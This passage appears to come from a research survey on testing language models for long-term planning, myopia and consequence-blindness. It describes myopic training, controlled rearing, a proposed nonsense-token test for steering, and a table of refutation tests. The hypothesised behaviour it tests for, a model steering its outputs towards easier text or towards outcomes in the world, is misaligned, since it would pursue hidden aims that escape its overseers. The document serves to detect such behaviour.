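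Models trained to be myopic, with the training signal from later tokens blocked, can serve the same purpose in tests of planning. In two toy puzzles, Rofin and colleagues used probes to read a feature from positions where it was useless for predicting the next token. The probes were least reliable when the model was myopic and also had separate parameters for the two halves of the text. They did better when the halves shared parameters, even though training still could not reward preparation for later tokens. Researchers should therefore test any method meant to detect preparation on myopic models with shared parameters. The fraction of these models in which it finds preparation is its false-positive rate.

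Comparing a myopic model with an ordinary one can also reveal a pattern that the difference in their average loss would hide. The myopic GPT-2 trained by Wu and colleagues predicted the start of a passage better than the ordinary one did, because it used no computation to prepare for later tokens, but it soon fell behind. This is what one would expect if the ordinary model's preparation for later tokens makes its early predictions slightly less accurate and improves its later ones by more.

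### Checkpoints of open models

Some developers publish a finished model along with its training text and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Researchers can use these to find out when a property appeared. If a base model already plans rhymes, post-training cannot be the original cause. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, as in the Psych-201 study, separates the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

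Researchers can also repeat an open training process exactly. Rofin and colleagues retrained their small networks from the same random starting point, with the examples in the same order. This let them measure at each step what was driving a feature's development, which they could not have learned from the finished network alone.

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss when a change happened. The Pythia models' fit to brain data rose mostly within the first 8 billion tokens, and their later checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. If the early checkpoints had been that far apart, the first trained checkpoint would already have shown the final level, and the comparison with grammar scores would have been impossible.

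Many properties improve together during training, so the fact that two of them do is weak evidence that one causes the other. A single training run may also not be typical. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared how well models trained on children's stories and models trained on programming code fit brain activity, and repeated the training from five random starting points for each collection of text. A difference between two collections means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs on the same collection.

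### Training on edited text

To show that something in the training text causes a behaviour, researchers can change the text and train again. Linguists call this controlled rearing or filtered corpus training. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses it to study how a learner could discover, without being corrected, that some sentences are wrong. English speakers avoid "explain me this", perhaps because they keep hearing "explain this to me" in its place, or perhaps because they have heard "explain" so often in other patterns. These two kinds of evidence occur together in ordinary text, but researchers can remove one and keep the other.

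The method could also test whether a model copies a human procedure. Suppose the training text includes many answers by pupils who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, but the experimenters remove every problem with a zero in the top number. They then ask the model to predict these pupils' answer to 50 − 27. A model that learned the rule will predict 37, but memorised answers to other problems would give it no basis for that prediction.

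Training a large model from scratch for each test would cost too much. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper procedure in *Rewriting History*. They choose test questions that a model learned to answer between two checkpoints, find documents in the training text from that interval that might be responsible, edit them, and repeat only that part of the training. For a question about the capital of France, they would look for documents that mention both "Paris" and "France" and edit them so the names no longer occur together.

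Removing the identified documents did not always prevent the model from learning a fact. The search may miss documents that convey the fact in other words, and the earlier checkpoint may already contain part of it. A behaviour that survives the editing may therefore still come partly from the text. If the behaviour disappears, the edited documents mattered, though others may have too.

Using invented material avoids the problem of missed documents, because the rest of the training text never mentions it. *LECAT* (2026) studies how models learn to associate a category with a feature. The experimenters made up two categories, the "valins", who are poor, and the "pezzdens", which are fast, and inserted text about them after every hundred samples of a collection of children's stories. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 68 million parameters from scratch on the combined text and averaged its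 scores over 265 late checkpoints, so that no single checkpoint could decide the result. This control makes the experiment less realistic, since the model was small and trained mostly on simple stories.

### The nonsense-token test

A participant in an online discussion proposed a test for whether a model sacrifices accuracy on the current token to make later tokens easier to predict. The experimenters choose a token that never occurs in the training text, such as "jrzxd", and insert long runs of it at random places in the middle of sentences. Once a run has begun, each later "jrzxd" is easy to predict. After training a model on the edited text, they check whether it predicts the start of a run more often than runs actually start.

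Suppose a run starts at one position in 10,000 and lasts for 100 tokens. An accurate predictor gives the first "jrzxd" a probability of 0.0001. A model that gave it 0.01 instead would increase its average loss at each ordinary position by about 0.0095 (using natural logarithms). If the model's predictions determined the text, the higher probability would also produce more runs. A small model's loss on ordinary text is about 3 per token, so each extra run would reduce the total loss by nearly 300, and the average reduction per position would be about 300 times the increase. In text-prediction training, the text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot add runs to it. A consequence-blind model should therefore keep the probability close to 0.0001.

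Another participant doubted that the experiment had anything to do with planning ahead. The objection is right that it doesn't test for cognitive myopia, since a model could work out a whole chess game in advance and still give "jrzxd" exactly the right probability. The experiment does test for consequence-blindness, but it only detects models that steer towards text that is easy to predict, so a model with some other aim would pass.

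Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment, which would need two controls. One is another nonsense token, inserted equally often but always alone and followed by ordinary text. A model might overestimate all rare tokens, so only a preference for the token that begins a run would suggest steering. The other control is a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for producing text that it finds easy to predict. The proposer expected that some forms of reinforcement learning could produce steering, and that GPT-3's training would not. If the test did not detect steering in the reinforcement-learning model either, a negative result for the original model would not be evidence against steering.

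### Published tests and changed wording

A model can match people on a famous experiment because its training data included the paper. For COGGYM, Wu and colleagues checked for this contamination by asking models to name the source papers. This check can miss some contamination, because a model might have learned a result from a textbook and still be unable to name the paper.

Testing a model on new material is safer than using published text it may have memorized. Hanna and Ameisen had a model write 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics, so that the models they tested could not complete the rhymes from memory. Comparisons with people also require new human answers, which take more time and money to collect.

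Small changes to a known test can reveal whether a model has learned more than the test itself. In a classic task about beliefs, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the model has to say what someone who reads the label will think is inside. If the bag is transparent, the answer changes to popcorn. Ullman (2023) found that language models failed on trivial alterations of this kind. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on his paper, so researchers have to keep inventing new alterations.

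People also answer differently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, so a model that does the same has not necessarily failed. To test human-likeness, experimenters have to give the altered version to people too. If people and the model shift in the same direction by about the same amount, that supports the assumption. The results should also cover many experiments, since Wu and colleagues found that a model could match people well on one experiment and badly on another from the same paper.

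### From small models to unreleased ones

The assumption that text-prediction training doesn't produce long-term planning is about base models, but companies often release only the assistants made from their largest ones. Outside researchers then have to test smaller open models and extrapolate.

Trends within one family of models can mislead. Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break than at the next token. The difference was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in the largest model of each family. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted no difference in the larger ones. In Gemma 3, a difference of 0.11 was already visible at 1 billion parameters, and it rose to 0.38 at 27 billion.

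A smooth trend can also reverse, as the trend between text prediction and fit to human reading times did. In COGGYM, larger open models produced closer matches, and Wu and colleagues extended this trend with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of model size. The line is a reasonable forecast for a somewhat larger model trained in a similar way, but a poor basis for claims about a model a hundred times larger, trained on different text.

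Researchers can test an extrapolation before relying on it by predicting the result for the next size in an open model family and then measuring it. For an unreleased base model, the developer would have to run the test itself or give outside evaluators access.

### A test for each form of the two assumptions

The table lists, for each form of the two assumptions, a test that could refute it. Each refutation applies to the model tested and requires the controls described above. The test in the last row requires a whole pattern of choices, because a single output that brings about some result might just be the most likely text. The table leaves out the hidden-incentive test, which evaluates training methods.

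| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answers as people | Give people and the model new questions, in several wordings | The model differs from people much more than two groups of people differ from each other |
| The model uses the same algorithm as people | Find an intermediate step that only the human method needs, such as the carried 1, and look for it in the model by probing and intervention | The answer depends on the steps of another method, and changing those steps changes it as that method predicts |
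| The model has the same motives as people | Create new situations in which a human motive and a rival motive lead to different choices, and vary the simulated character | The choices follow the rival motive whichever character the model is producing |
| The model computes nothing about the future (cognitive myopia) | Change its representation of a coming noun just before the article | The article changes to fit the new noun |
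| The model computes nothing for the sake of later tokens (prediction myopia) | Find a feature that is useless for the next token, remove it, and compare with a model trained myopically | Later predictions get worse while the next one does not, and the myopic model lacks the feature |
| The model does not steer towards easier text (one form of consequence-blindness) | Train it on text with inserted runs of a nonsense token | It predicts the start of a run too often, but not a control token that occurs equally often |
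| The model has no aims about the world outside the text | Change which wording brings about some outcome, without changing which wording is most likely in human text | Its choice of wording keeps changing so as to bring about the same outcome, whichever character it is producing |
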